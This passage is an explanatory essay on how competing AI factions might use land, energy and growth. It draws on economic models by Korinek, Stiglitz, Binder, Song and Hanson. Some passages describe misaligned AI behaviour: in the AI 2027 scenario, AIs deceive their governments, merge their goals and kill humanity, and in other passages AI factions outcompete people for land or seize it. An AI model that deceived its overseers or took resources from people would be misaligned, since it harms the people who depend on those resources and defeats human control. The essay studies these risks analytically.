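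The result depends on land or energy being fixed. If machines and factories are the only inputs, and owners can build as many as they like, Korinek and Stiglitz find that wages can stay the same. The human share of income falls toward zero, but nobody has to become poorer. In practice, land is not completely fixed. High land prices have led people to build skyscrapers, and Korinek thinks they may eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth. The model therefore describes what happens to an economy if it outgrows the land it can reach. How soon that might happen depends on how fast automated industry grows.

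The result also depends on machines being able to do everything. Korinek describes a simulation in which a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they later recover because there are always some tasks that only people do. Customers might insist on a human therapist, priest or footballer. These jobs could support many people in an economy with human customers, but would support very few if AI factions traded mainly with each other, since the factions would have no obvious need for such services.

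AI factions could also escape the Malthusian limit as people did, by choosing to multiply more slowly. But a faction that stopped building machines while they still paid for themselves would fall behind its rivals and risk being conquered. Human parents don't normally face that risk when they have fewer children.

### Comparative advantage

When two sides trade, both gain if each concentrates on what it is relatively good at. Some economists use this principle, called comparative advantage, to reply that people will always be able to earn something by trading with machines, even if machines are better at every job. But the principle doesn't guarantee any minimum level of wages.

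| | Solar panels inspected in a day | Scrap sorted in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 1,000 kg |
| Person | 1 | 50 kg |

The machine is 100 times better at inspecting panels but only 20 times better at sorting scrap, so the person has a comparative advantage in sorting. If she sorts 50 kilograms, she frees the machine for a twentieth of a day, enough to inspect five more panels. She gives up only one inspection, which leaves a net gain of four to share.

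But no employer will pay her more than a twentieth of a machine's daily cost. If the machine costs $20 a day, she can earn at most $1. If her food costs $2, she will starve even if she does the job in which she has a comparative advantage. When the price of machines falls to $2 a day, she can earn at most 10 cents. Korinek makes the same point about horses. They have always had a comparative advantage over people in some jobs, but they still lost most of their economic value to the combustion engine.

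Voluntary trade can't leave a worker worse off than she would be without it, as long as she keeps what she already has. If she owns a field that feeds her, she can ignore the machines and go on farming, but if she rents it, her landlord might get a better offer from a solar company. So comparative advantage gives much more protection to people who own the means to feed themselves than to people who have only their labor to sell.

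### Solar panels in place of crops

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which this happens to nearly everyone. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, first as household helpers and assistants to professionals. People come to see them as friends, and the robots win legal rights in more and more places. In 2030 fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and to pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do almost all valuable work and become the main consumers, and people become a minority of both customers and voters.

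Solar panels and other equipment for machines then replace crops in one region after another because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining people die within a few years. The machines kill some violent protesters, but people are already starving before the protests and would have kept starving without them. There is no war, and the outcome doesn't require an arms race between factions.

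Robots are unlikely to be that common by 2027, but the story would work just as well with later dates.

The amount of land is a bigger difficulty. At the acreage of solar panels per gigawatt that data centers would need, covering all American farmland would meet a constant demand of about 37,000 gigawatts, more than ten times the world's average electricity use in 2024. Machines would threaten the food supply in this way only if they used an enormous amount of power and their panels were built on farmland rather than in deserts.

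Rising food prices would also normally correct the shortage, because growing food would eventually pay better than generating electricity. This fails in the story because hungry people have no money, as in the Bengal famine of 1943. But Critch and Tsimerman don't explain who owns the farmland. If people owned it, rent from the solar panels would give them money for food. It would also help if the robots kept their promise to give their earnings to charity.

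### When people own the land

In the example with 1,500 machines, land earns 400 units of rent. If each of the 100 people owned one unit of land, each would receive 4 in rent and 0.25 in wages, more than four times what they need. If a few people owned all the land, the government could tax the rent to top up everyone's wage from 0.25 to 1. This would take 75 units, or about 19 percent of the rent. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that such a tax need not reduce output, since taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it.

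Owning machines would help less in the long run, because in the model each machine ends up earning only enough to cover its upkeep. Pueyo adds that companies that paid dividends to people would grow more slowly than those that reinvested everything, and might lose out to them. This argument is more convincing for companies with no human owners, because while shareholders control a company, they can sell their shares or vote for a dividend.

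Land rents might not rise at all. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good that becomes ever cheaper, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can consume or use to make the automated good. Total scarcity rent is

rent = (*β*/*γ*) × (*M* − *qX*)

Here *M* is the amount of the general resource, *q* is the price of the automated good and *X* is the quantity people buy. The ratio *β*/*γ* measures how much people want the fixed good compared with the general resource. Rent therefore rises only if total spending on the automated good, *qX*, falls. Suppose *M* is 100, *β* equals *γ*, and automation cuts the price by 90 percent.

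| | Price | Quantity | Spending | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| People buy the same amount | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 96 |
| People buy ten times as much | 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 60 |
| People buy twenty times as much | 0.1 | 800 | 80 | 20 |

Which of these happens depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. When everyone is alike, rent rises if consuming 1 percent more of it lowers the value of the next unit by more than 1 percent, and falls if the drop is smaller.

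Song's paper is a single-author preprint. Song used AI extensively and states that the proofs still need a final manual check. The rent equation is easy to verify, though, because it follows from the assumption that people divide their remaining money between the other two goods in fixed proportions. The equation is a good reason to doubt that automation always makes land more expensive.

Song's model is less reassuring about AI factions, which might always want more computing. In the model, heavy spending on the automated good keeps rents down only because making that good requires no land. Data centers and solar panels do require land, so a faction that kept buying computing would also keep bidding for land.

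The model is more useful for working out who gets to use the land. If land and the general resource matter equally, the share of land a group gets to use is the average of its share of purchasing power and its share of land ownership. Suppose people have 2 percent of the purchasing power and AI factions have the rest. People would get to use 51 percent of the land if they owned all of it, but only 1 percent if they owned none.

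People might not remain owners for long, since AI factions could offer very high prices and people might be less patient than the factions. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that governments may need to stop people from selling their land to AI systems and give people permanent rights to a supply of energy, creating a kind of human reservation. Governments could instead pay people an income that rose with the price of land and energy. Either policy would keep people alive in the example, even if their labor were worth nothing.

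### Whether ownership would last

All of these protections need someone to enforce them. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that they assume superintelligent AI systems would not use their power to cancel people's property rights. They compare people trying to control such systems to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this protection without any sudden takeover. States have relied on their citizens for taxes, labor and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and respect their rights. A state that got its revenue from AI companies would have much less reason to do so. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay comfortable for a while by owning capital or receiving public payments,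 but they think AI systems could eventually outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, until even necessities became unaffordable.

Property rights might not protect people from AI factions, even if the factions had reasons to respect property. Each faction would have factories and power plants that it didn't want the others to take, and a general rule against seizure could be simpler than one that allowed seizure from humans. But such a rule would mostly depend on each faction's ability to retaliate, which people would lack. A faction in a close race would also save a great deal by taking land instead of renting it.

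The United States once reserved land for people with little power over its government. Native American tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress passed the Dawes Act. The act split much of this land into individual plots and opened the leftover land to settlers. Many owners sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes, and by 1934 the tribes had only about 48 million acres. Congress ended the policy that year, even though it did not depend on the tribes for soldiers or taxes. A powerful state can therefore choose to protect people it doesn't need, but in this case it acted after they had lost about two thirds of their land.

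## Automated economies that race to grow

Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an industrial economy that needed no human workers could double its output about once a year. The world economy now takes about twenty years to double. At the faster pace, an AI faction that spent half its output on people would soon be much weaker than a rival that put everything into new factories. Growth that fast could also reach the Earth's limits within about a decade.

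### How fast factories could copy themselves

Building factories much faster than the workforce grows makes little sense today, because nobody would be there to run them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If robots did all the work, factories could make their own workers. The economy could then grow as fast as machines, buildings and power plants could produce more of themselves.

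The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate. Suppose an economy has 150 machines. One hundred of them each build one new machine a year, and the other 50 each make enough metal for two new machines. The economy adds 100 machines a year to its 150, a growth rate of 0.67. Any other division of the work would be slower, because it would leave either metal unused or machine builders idle. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the rate drops to 0.57.

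A real economy has hundreds of industries, and a similar balance has to hold for the product of each one:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists each industry's output. *A* gives the materials each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *K* the equipment and buildings it needs, all per unit of output. The Von Neumann growth rate is the value of *g* at which all industries grow at the same rate and nothing goes to households.

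Binder takes these quantities from US government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilize.

The calculation assumes that robots and computers replace all workers but that technology otherwise stays the same. A robot body costs $30,000 and pays for itself in about six weeks if it works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour. A server replaces more than a hundred workers, but that figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

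Each row of the table adds another cost to those above it. The rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate.

| | Yearly growth rate, today's working hours | Yearly growth rate, around the clock | Doubling time, around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace labor | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
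| Equipment takes a month to come into use and buildings take six | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The result is fairly robust. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers the second row's round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.46. A two-year delay for buildings lowers it to 0.49. Metals are plentiful enough for several doublings, and aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is a bigger problem, because quadrupling the economy would use up most of what remains. Similar calculations for other rich countries mostly give rates between 0.39, for Germany, and 0.68, for France.

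A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how much faster growth could be if factories no longer had to accommodate people. They could do without offices and drivers' cabs, and owners would build cheaper machines that wore out sooner. Some older methods would become attractive again, since a steel mill in 1947 used more workers but less machinery. In this case, Binder's central estimate for the doubling time is four to eight months.

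In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year or less. They expect one to five doublings before experience with making robots doubles the growth rate. They think doubling might eventually take only days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They call the paper a rough research note. The comparison with animals is weak evidence, because fruit flies find their food ready-made, while making robots requires mining copper and building power stations.

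### From consumer goods to machinery

The fastest-growing economy would look very different from today's.

| | Share of US output today | Share at the fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six industries would grow from about a tenth of output to more than three fifths. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent of output and data centers 0.5 percent. Production for households would disappear because the calculation leaves nothing for them.

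The change would take several years, since today's economy makes few of the machines that build other machines. Binder finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The transition model assumes that planners would hold people's consumption at its current level so that living standards don't fall, so we can't use it to predict whether AI factions would do the same.

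Even so, Binder expects investors to start outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would at first raise the prices of physical goods. Higher prices would crowd out other buyers, as in the memory-chip shortage of 2026, but across much more of the economy. Many people might also find work in factories while the boom lasted.

In the model, reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output hardly speeds up the transition, because the machinery and metal industries can only expand so fast. Scrapping buildings for their materials saves a few months at most. A faction racing to grow would therefore gain little from taking people's houses or restaurants. It would gain more from taking their electricity, because energy is the slowest essential industry to expand and American homes use more than a third of the country's electricity.

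### Doubts about explosive growth

Economists usually call growth explosive if it reaches about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the normal rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that these economists are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology.

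The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) is more skeptical. It points out that the simplest models of explosive growth depend heavily on the exact value of one parameter, α. In these models, output is *A* × *K*ᵅ, where *K* is the stock of machines. Doubling the machines always doubles output if α is exactly 1, but growth eventually fades if α is even slightly lower.

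This is a good reason to doubt that explosive growth could last forever, but the resource argument doesn't depend on that. With α at 0.9, the growth rate would still be almost three quarters of its original value after the stock of machines had grown 25-fold.

The Foundation for American Innovation also objects that production needs consumers. If owners spent all their income on more factories, output would outrun demand and profits would collapse. That could well stop a company that builds factories to make money. But an AI faction that wanted machines for their own sake, or for their military value, would itself be the customer, as governments were for tanks in 1943.

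Tasks that machines can't do are a more serious obstacle. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines add little to output if people still have to do the next step by hand. Binder answers that if people had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen tasks could move into it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. This assumes that the workers could learn the remaining task. Either way, factions would still need people to do it.

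Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the calculation starts from full automation, and Binder accepts that current AI systems are not close to it.

### What it costs to keep people alive

Binder uses an example to show how consumption becomes a handicap. Two countries start with equal economies, each able to grow at a rate of 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and so grows at 0.40. After two years the first has grown 5.0-fold and the second 2.2-fold, so the first produces a little over twice as much.

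But keeping people alive would take much less than half of a modern economy's output. The table repeats the example with different levels of spending on people by the second country, or AI faction.

| Spending on people | Rival's output compared with the spender's, after 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half of output | 2.2 times | 55 times |
| 10% of output | 1.17 times | 2.2 times |
| 1% of output | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
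| Fixed amount, 10% of output at the start | 1.09 times | 1.11 times |
| Fixed amount, 1% of output at the start | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |

If people always need 1 percent of output, a rival that gives them nothing is only 8 percent ahead after ten years. If they instead need a fixed amount of food and power every year, the share they need shrinks as the economy grows. When that amount begins as a share *f* of output, the rival's lead can never exceed a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). The effect is like a one-time delay of about seven weeks if *f* is 10 percent, or less than five days if it is 1 percent.

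Ten percent is the more realistic figure for the start, because supporting everyone alive at $800 a year (in 1990 dollars), the amount used earlier for the Second World War, would take very roughly a tenth of today's world output. A faction that began with only a small part of the world economy could not afford that alone. But one with half of the world economy could support half of humanity and end up about 10 percent behind a rival that supported nobody. If both put the same share of their output into arms, a contest with a decisiveness of 1 would then give it 47 percent of the prize instead of 50 percent. More decisive weapons would make the same gap more dangerous, so a faction in a very close race might still refuse to support anyone.

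The race therefore threatens people's chances of getting richer more than it threatens their food. A faction that promised people a constant half of its growing economy would soon lose to its rivals, but keeping everyone at a fixed, modest standard of living would hardly slow it down after a few years. The first few years would be the most dangerous, because machines and electricity would still be scarce and people's needs would still take a large share of output.

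### When growth reaches the Earth's limits

An economy that grew at 0.80 a year for ten years would end up almost 3,000 times as large as it began, far more than the Earth could support. One limit is heat, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up warming their surroundings. The Earth's surface measures about 510 trillion square meters, so adding one watt of heat per square meter would take 510 terawatts. People now use about 20 terawatts from all sources, so reaching 510 would require a 25-fold increase, or 4.7 doublings.

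The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 extra watts per square meter and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. If waste heat has a similar effect, each extra watt per square meter adds roughly 0.8°C.

| Added heat per square meter | Power use | Doublings from today | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 watt | 510 terawatts | 4.7 | 0.8°C |
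| 4 watts | 2,040 terawatts | 6.7 | 3°C |
| 10 watts | 5,100 terawatts | 8.0 | 8°C |

If the world's energy use doubled in four years, then again in two, then every 1.2 years, it would reach 510 terawatts in about nine years. Four years later it would reach 5,100 terawatts, enough to make much of the planet unlivable. At 2 percent growth a year, reaching even 510 terawatts would take about 160 years.

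Solar power would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But it takes up land. At the acreage per gigawatt used earlier for data centers, 510 terawatts would need about 12 billion acres of panels. That is a third of the world's land, or about as much as all its farms and pastures. Factions could put panels in deserts and on the sea first, but after another doubling or two there would be little room left for anything else.

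These limits affect how much sparing people slows growth. While the economy can still expand, feeding people delays growth only slightly. Once the land is full, a faction can grow only by taking land from someone else, and every farm takes up land that could hold solar panels. Heat is an even harder problem because it spreads. One generous faction could feed many people on its own, but it couldn't keep the planet cool while its rivals went on heating it. That would take an agreement among all the factions or a move into outer space.

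Carbon dioxide could do serious damage earlier. Binder thinks a growing economy would probably have to give up fossil fuels because of oil depletion and the climate. He estimates that an economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year at the costs expected for 2030. One that kept burning fossil fuels would grow at 0.58, even if oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment. After five years, the fossil-fuel economy would be almost twice as large as the solar one. Giving people 1 percent of output would leave a faction only about 4 percent behind over the same period, so protecting the climate could slow a faction much more than feeding people. The gap in growth shrinks as solar power and batteries get cheaper, and it largely disappears for work that can stop at night.

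### Rivals that merge before they reach human land

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario with two endings. In the race ending, an American AI, Agent-5, and a Chinese one, DeepCent-2, both have aims that their makers didn't intend. In 2028 each tells its own government that the other country is building terrible weapons. Both governments respond by setting up special economic zones where the AI plans production. Some of the new factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the capacity goes into building more factories. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

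Up to this point the story is close to the resource argument. But in 2029 the two AIs publicly agree to end the arms race, and together they design a successor, Consensus-1, to pursue a compromise between their aims. Each side replaces its old systems with the new one under inspection. A side that cheated partway through would have to fight the part of its own infrastructure that already ran Consensus-1. The AIs avoid the commitment problem by building a single system that both can trust, and Consensus-1 then has no rival.

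The robot economy runs out of room in early 2030, after filling the zones and large parts of the ocean. By then the AIs are no longer rivals. People aren't short of resources, and most live on a luxurious basic income. This is consistent with the calculation that supporting people takes very little of a fast-growing economy's resources. Consensus-1 builds around them for about three months. In mid-2030 it decides they are too much of an obstacle and uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone. Drones hunt down most of the survivors.

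These are deliberate killings, so they fall outside the resource argument, although the motive is partly a wish for land. The scenario is also only a best guess from when it was written, offered as one of many possible futures. Its main challenge to the resource argument is that AI factions able to wreck the Earth might also be able to stop competing first. Even then, the merger wouldn't save anyone. Consensus-1 could have left people their cities without falling behind a competitor, but neither of the AIs that designed it cared whether people survived.

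## Hanson's model of racing interstellar colonists

Two AI factions on the same planet can bargain, as the fictional Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 did before they merged. Colonists spreading among the stars would find that much harder, because a message between them could take years to arrive. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what such colonists would do if they raced for unclaimed stars and nobody could enforce any rules. He wrote the paper to help astronomers decide what signs of alien civilizations to look for. It isn't about AI, but it gives a mathematical argument that competition can decide how racers use resources, whatever they originally wanted.

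### Seeds and oases

In the model, space is almost empty except for *oases*, such as stars, which hold the useful resources. A *seed* is a craft that lands at an oasis, builds a colony from what it finds there and launches more seeds. The *leading edge* is the outermost line of colonies, with only unclaimed oases ahead of it. The argument depends on three main assumptions.

- Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first.
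- Colonists want different things, and each colony can act on its own preferences.
- The race has gone on long enough for the fastest strategies to pull ahead of the rest.

Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that oases are alike and evenly spread, and that each seed gets only one attempt at landing. The colonists compete for new oases and don't fight over old ones.

Together these assumptions produce a selection effect, in which only those who behave in a certain way remain in the race. A colony that stops to build concert halls may live well, but its descendants won't be at the leading edge. After long enough, everyone at the leading edge will be descended from colonists who did whatever was fastest.

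### The growth condition

The number of surviving seeds that each colony sends to the next generation of oases is

*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C* × *A*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the distance a seed flies and *v* is its speed, so the flight takes *x*/*v*.
- *T* is the time from one landing to the next generation's landing. Subtracting the flight leaves *T* − *x*/*v* for growth at the oasis.
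- *R* is what the colony has built up in that time, after paying for its launching equipment.
- *C* is the cost of launching one seed. Faster or tougher seeds cost more.
- *A* is the number of seeds a colony has to launch for one, on average, to survive the flight. It rises with distance.

The colony can afford *R*/*C* seeds, and dividing by *A* gives the number that survive.

A family of colonies that moves forward by *x* every *T* years has an average speed of *x*/*T*. If *G* is below 1, the family dies out. If *G* is above 1, each colony produces more survivors than it needs to replace itself, so some of its descendants could launch slightly earlier or fly slightly farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. The colonists who stay in front are therefore those with the highest *x*/*T* that keeps *G* at 1 or more. At that speed *G* is exactly 1, which means that, on average, only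 one of the seeds a colony launches survives to settle a new oasis.

For example, suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and half of those still flying fail every 10 light-years. A colony then needs two seeds for a trip of 10 light-years, four for 20, and so on. The number of seeds a colony can send at each age is also hypothetical, and it grows more slowly as the best resources run out.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Flight time | Average speed |
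|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 light-years | 20 years | 25% of light speed |
| 40 | 32 | 50 light-years | 100 years | 36% |
| 60 | 128 | 70 light-years | 140 years | 35% |
| 80 | 256 | 80 light-years | 160 years | 33% |

Launching after 40 years is the fastest of these options. The colony builds 32 seeds and 31 of them fail, so all its growth goes into replacing losses.

Colonists would also devote far more resources to each seed to make it tougher. If better shielding meant that half the seeds failed every 20 light-years instead of every 10, fewer than six seeds could replace 32. A colony would therefore be willing to put almost six times as many resources into each seed. By the same arithmetic, Hanson finds that a million seeds can be worth as much as a trillion that are half as tough.

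A colony that kept half its resources for comfort could launch only 16 seeds after 40 years. One of them would survive a trip of 40 light-years, so the family would advance at 33 percent of light speed instead of 36. After 100,000 years, it would be about 2,400 light-years behind. If its colonies kept only 1 percent, the family would be about 30 light-years behind, less than one jump. Selection therefore works strongly against large luxuries but only weakly against small ones.

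In Hanson's model, if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the leading edge wait to leave an oasis until growth there has begun to slow. He suggests that colonists with the same priorities would not leave our solar system in earnest until growth here slowed too. This would be bad for humans, because they live where the race would start and the racers would want to build up there before leaving.

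### What the colonists leave behind

The colonists in Hanson's model leave large amounts of resources untouched, although the paper's title suggests that they consume everything. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in a hurry ignore resources that would take too long to return what was invested in them. Building collectors around a star to catch most of its light might be too slow, for example. This was part of the model's appeal, because astronomers had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of the light of each of 230 nearby stars like the Sun.

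Colonists never fill the last few oases in a region. As the region fills up, more seeds arrive to find their oasis taken. If a colony can launch at most 256 seeds, its family can't keep going where the chance of finding a free oasis is below 1 in 256, even if every seed survives the flight. When Hanson announced the paper on a mailing list in 1998, he wrote that it allowed for lone oases like ours but also predicted many used-up ones.

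Hanson never estimated what share of all resources the colonists would burn. The paper leaves *R* and *A* as general functions, so the share could be most of them or a very small part.

Hanson revised his picture of the regions behind the leading edge in his 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. In it, a few colonists who stay behind can change a region from "dead and empty to lively and full" by developing their own oasis and then sending seeds to abandoned ones nearby. They can keep what they hold because invading another star takes far more resources than defending one. The race selects only weakly against leaving anyone behind, so these settlers could want almost anything. Hanson estimated at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

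Leftover stars would be little help to people on Earth. These oases escape because the colonists overlook them or don't think them worth the trip, and neither could be true of Earth, where the colonists start.

### Racing first and living well later

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses a way to avoid this kind of selection that Carl Shulman proposed in 2012. Shulman compared colonists who want to fill the universe with happy lives with colonists who want only to spread. The first group can behave exactly like the second until there is nothing left to claim, and then use its resources for what it values. Until then, the only extra thing it has to carry is the instructions for what to do later.

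Those instructions would add very little to a seed that already held the designs for an entire industrial economy. If they slowed the seed by one part in a trillion, it would trail a seed without them by a hundredth of a light-year after 10 billion light-years, which is tiny compared with the gaps between stars. The delay also can't grow indefinitely, because the expansion of the universe puts everything more than about 15 billion light-years away out of reach. And computers can check copies of their instructions against each other, so the colonists' aims need not drift as genes do.

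This is a strong reply to the claim that selection must eliminate every aim except expansion. But it requires colonists to give up benefits now for the sake of a very distant future, and Assadi doubts that we can count on them to do so. The reply is also less useful for people who need food, since a faction that plans to be generous after the race can't help anyone who starves during it. It is more reassuring that keeping people alive takes few resources in a fast-growing economy, because a faction can provide them from the start.

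### A few long jumps

Selection needs many generations to change colonists' aims. Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that Hanson's colonists go through a great many generations because they make short trips. Sandberg and a colleague had earlier described how a civilization could use a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. Such a race would end in a few generations, leaving little time for colonists' aims to change.

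Extra fuel also brings less and less extra speed. Suppose a civilization makes a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them. With perfect engines, their speed as a fraction of the speed of light is

√(1 − *f*²)

If half the mass becomes probes, they reach 87 percent of light speed. If a tenth does, they reach 99.5 percent, and if a hundredth does, 99.995 percent. Going from a tenth to a hundredth uses ten times as much mass per probe to gain half a percentage point.

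Near light speed, an advantage of half a percentage point of the speed of light can still win a race, because over a billion light-years it means arriving 5 million years earlier. But collisions with dust and gas probably limit how fast probes can travel, and rivals who had all reached that limit could gain nothing from more fuel. They might then send huge numbers of extra probes in the hope that one got through first. Sandberg accepts that this kind of gambling could use up any amount of resources, though overall he does not expect large-scale settlement to waste much.

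Whether Hanson or Sandberg is right depends mainly on how dangerous long flights are. In the example where half the seeds fail every 10 light-years, a single jump of 1,000 light-years would take about 10³⁰ seeds, so nobody would attempt it. If half failed every 1,000 light-years, the same jump would take two seeds. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one trip. Nobody has sent a probe to another star at these speeds, so both are guessing at the failure rate.

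Sandberg also finds that a weaker group can win by gathering nearby resources before it sets off for a distant target. In one of his examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources travels directly to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival, with the other 20 percent, would need 361 years to make the same direct trip. If the rival first settles neighboring stars and uses their resources, it can arrive in 214 years. The stronger group could do the same, so both have a reason to take nearby resources first. A race for distant prizes would therefore not necessarily reduce the demand for resources at home.

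### Borders and interiors

In March 1998 Hanson discussed the paper on a mailing list with Wei Dai, a computer scientist. Dai suggested that colonists who shared an ancestor might respect each other's property, so that violations would happen only at the borders between such groups. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that a group which slowed down to enforce its rules would still have to worry about faster neighbors. Dai asked whether this pressure would apply only at the borders, and suggested that the interiors might stay relatively untouched if each group concentrated its resources there. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to see.

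Neither of them worked one out. Dai's idea is more plausible among the stars, because a colony far behind the border can't get supplies there in time to matter. On Earth, supplies from the interior can reach a border within days. In the First World War, the German army took men and horses from farms hundreds of kilometers from the trenches. An AI faction could likewise draw on all its territory to defend its border, so people in the interior would be no safer than people near the border.

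### Agreeing before the colonists leave

Several people on the mailing list objected that intelligent colonists would foresee the waste and prevent it. Hanson (2000), in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, answered that foresight and compassion aren't enough if colonists can't commit to an agreement. Companies that want to keep prices high have the same problem. They all gain if everyone sticks to the high price, but each gains more by secretly undercutting the others, so prices usually fall.

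Cheats would also be very hard to catch in space. Hanson called colonists who exceed the permitted pace "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before its land rush legally began. Police would have to overtake sooners who are already moving as fast as anyone can. By the time the police reached a stolen oasis, the sooners' seeds would have left for the next. Dai suggested that everyone could attack the sooners' descendants on sight, but that threat would do little to deter colonists who expect to stay ahead.

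Agreement is therefore possible only for a limited time, which Hanson's 2008 chapter calls the "crucial era". While the economy around Earth is growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun anyone who leaves without permission. This becomes harder as growth and innovation slow, and once enough varied colonists are far away and moving fast, nobody can restrain them. A strong central government that lasted through this period could set the pace of colonization for everyone.

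Assadi considers the same problem for competition of any kind. He calls a future *evolutionary* if competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming probably spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered the hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought over territory. Assadi sees three possible ways to avoid such a future: a world government, strong cooperation among separate powers, and a lasting advantage for defense. The people of the Andaman Islands had a defensive advantage and kept hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

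If all three fail, an evolutionary future follows. Suppose someone gives the first a 60 percent chance, and each of the others a 60 percent chance if the ones before it fail. The chance that all three fail is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent. Assadi argues that to dismiss the danger, someone must be very confident that at least one of the three will come about.

Advanced AI systems might find cooperation easier than people do. They could show each other their code or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. Assadi is not convinced, partly because of a 2015 programming contest. Contestants wrote software for nuclear disarmament inspections, and the software had to look honest but let one side cheat. The winning program could report a warhead when the object being inspected contained very little nuclear material. If experts can miss a trick like that in a short program, rival AI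 factions would have reason to distrust each other's code.

### How much applies on one planet

The assumption that nobody can enforce property rights holds only partly on Earth. Radio signals can reach the other side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second, so a faction that grabbed land would get no head start before its rivals responded. The factions could also divide up empty territory in advance, as governments do. But people's claims would be worth little if the people could neither defend them nor get a faction to do so, and the factions might treat a defenseless person's farm much like an unclaimed oasis.

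AI factions on Earth would also find it harder to defend what they own. Hanson's settlers keep their stars because an invader has to cross light-years of space, while an army on Earth only has to cross a border. The factions would therefore have to prepare for fights over what they already owned. The contest model of arms races includes such fights, but Hanson's 1998 model leaves them out.

Selection would have much less time to work among AI factions on Earth than among Hanson's colonists. In his numerical example, crossing 100,000 light-years takes about 2,000 generations of colonies. A machine economy on Earth might double only five to eight times before its waste heat became a serious problem, and there might be just a handful of factions. With so few competitors and so little time, there is little reason to expect that only pure racers would remain. Technology would also still be improving,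 which could let a faction that had fallen behind catch up.

Selection wouldn't be necessary, though, if one of the original factions already cared only about winning. The others might then have to match its pace or submit. On Earth they could threaten it, offer it a share or stop it by force. They would lose those options once its seeds were on their way to other stars, so every faction has a reason to settle the rules for space before anyone launches. Sandberg likewise warns that colonists could waste a great deal if they lose contact with each other before agreeing on good rules.

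## Earth and sunlight among competing superintelligences

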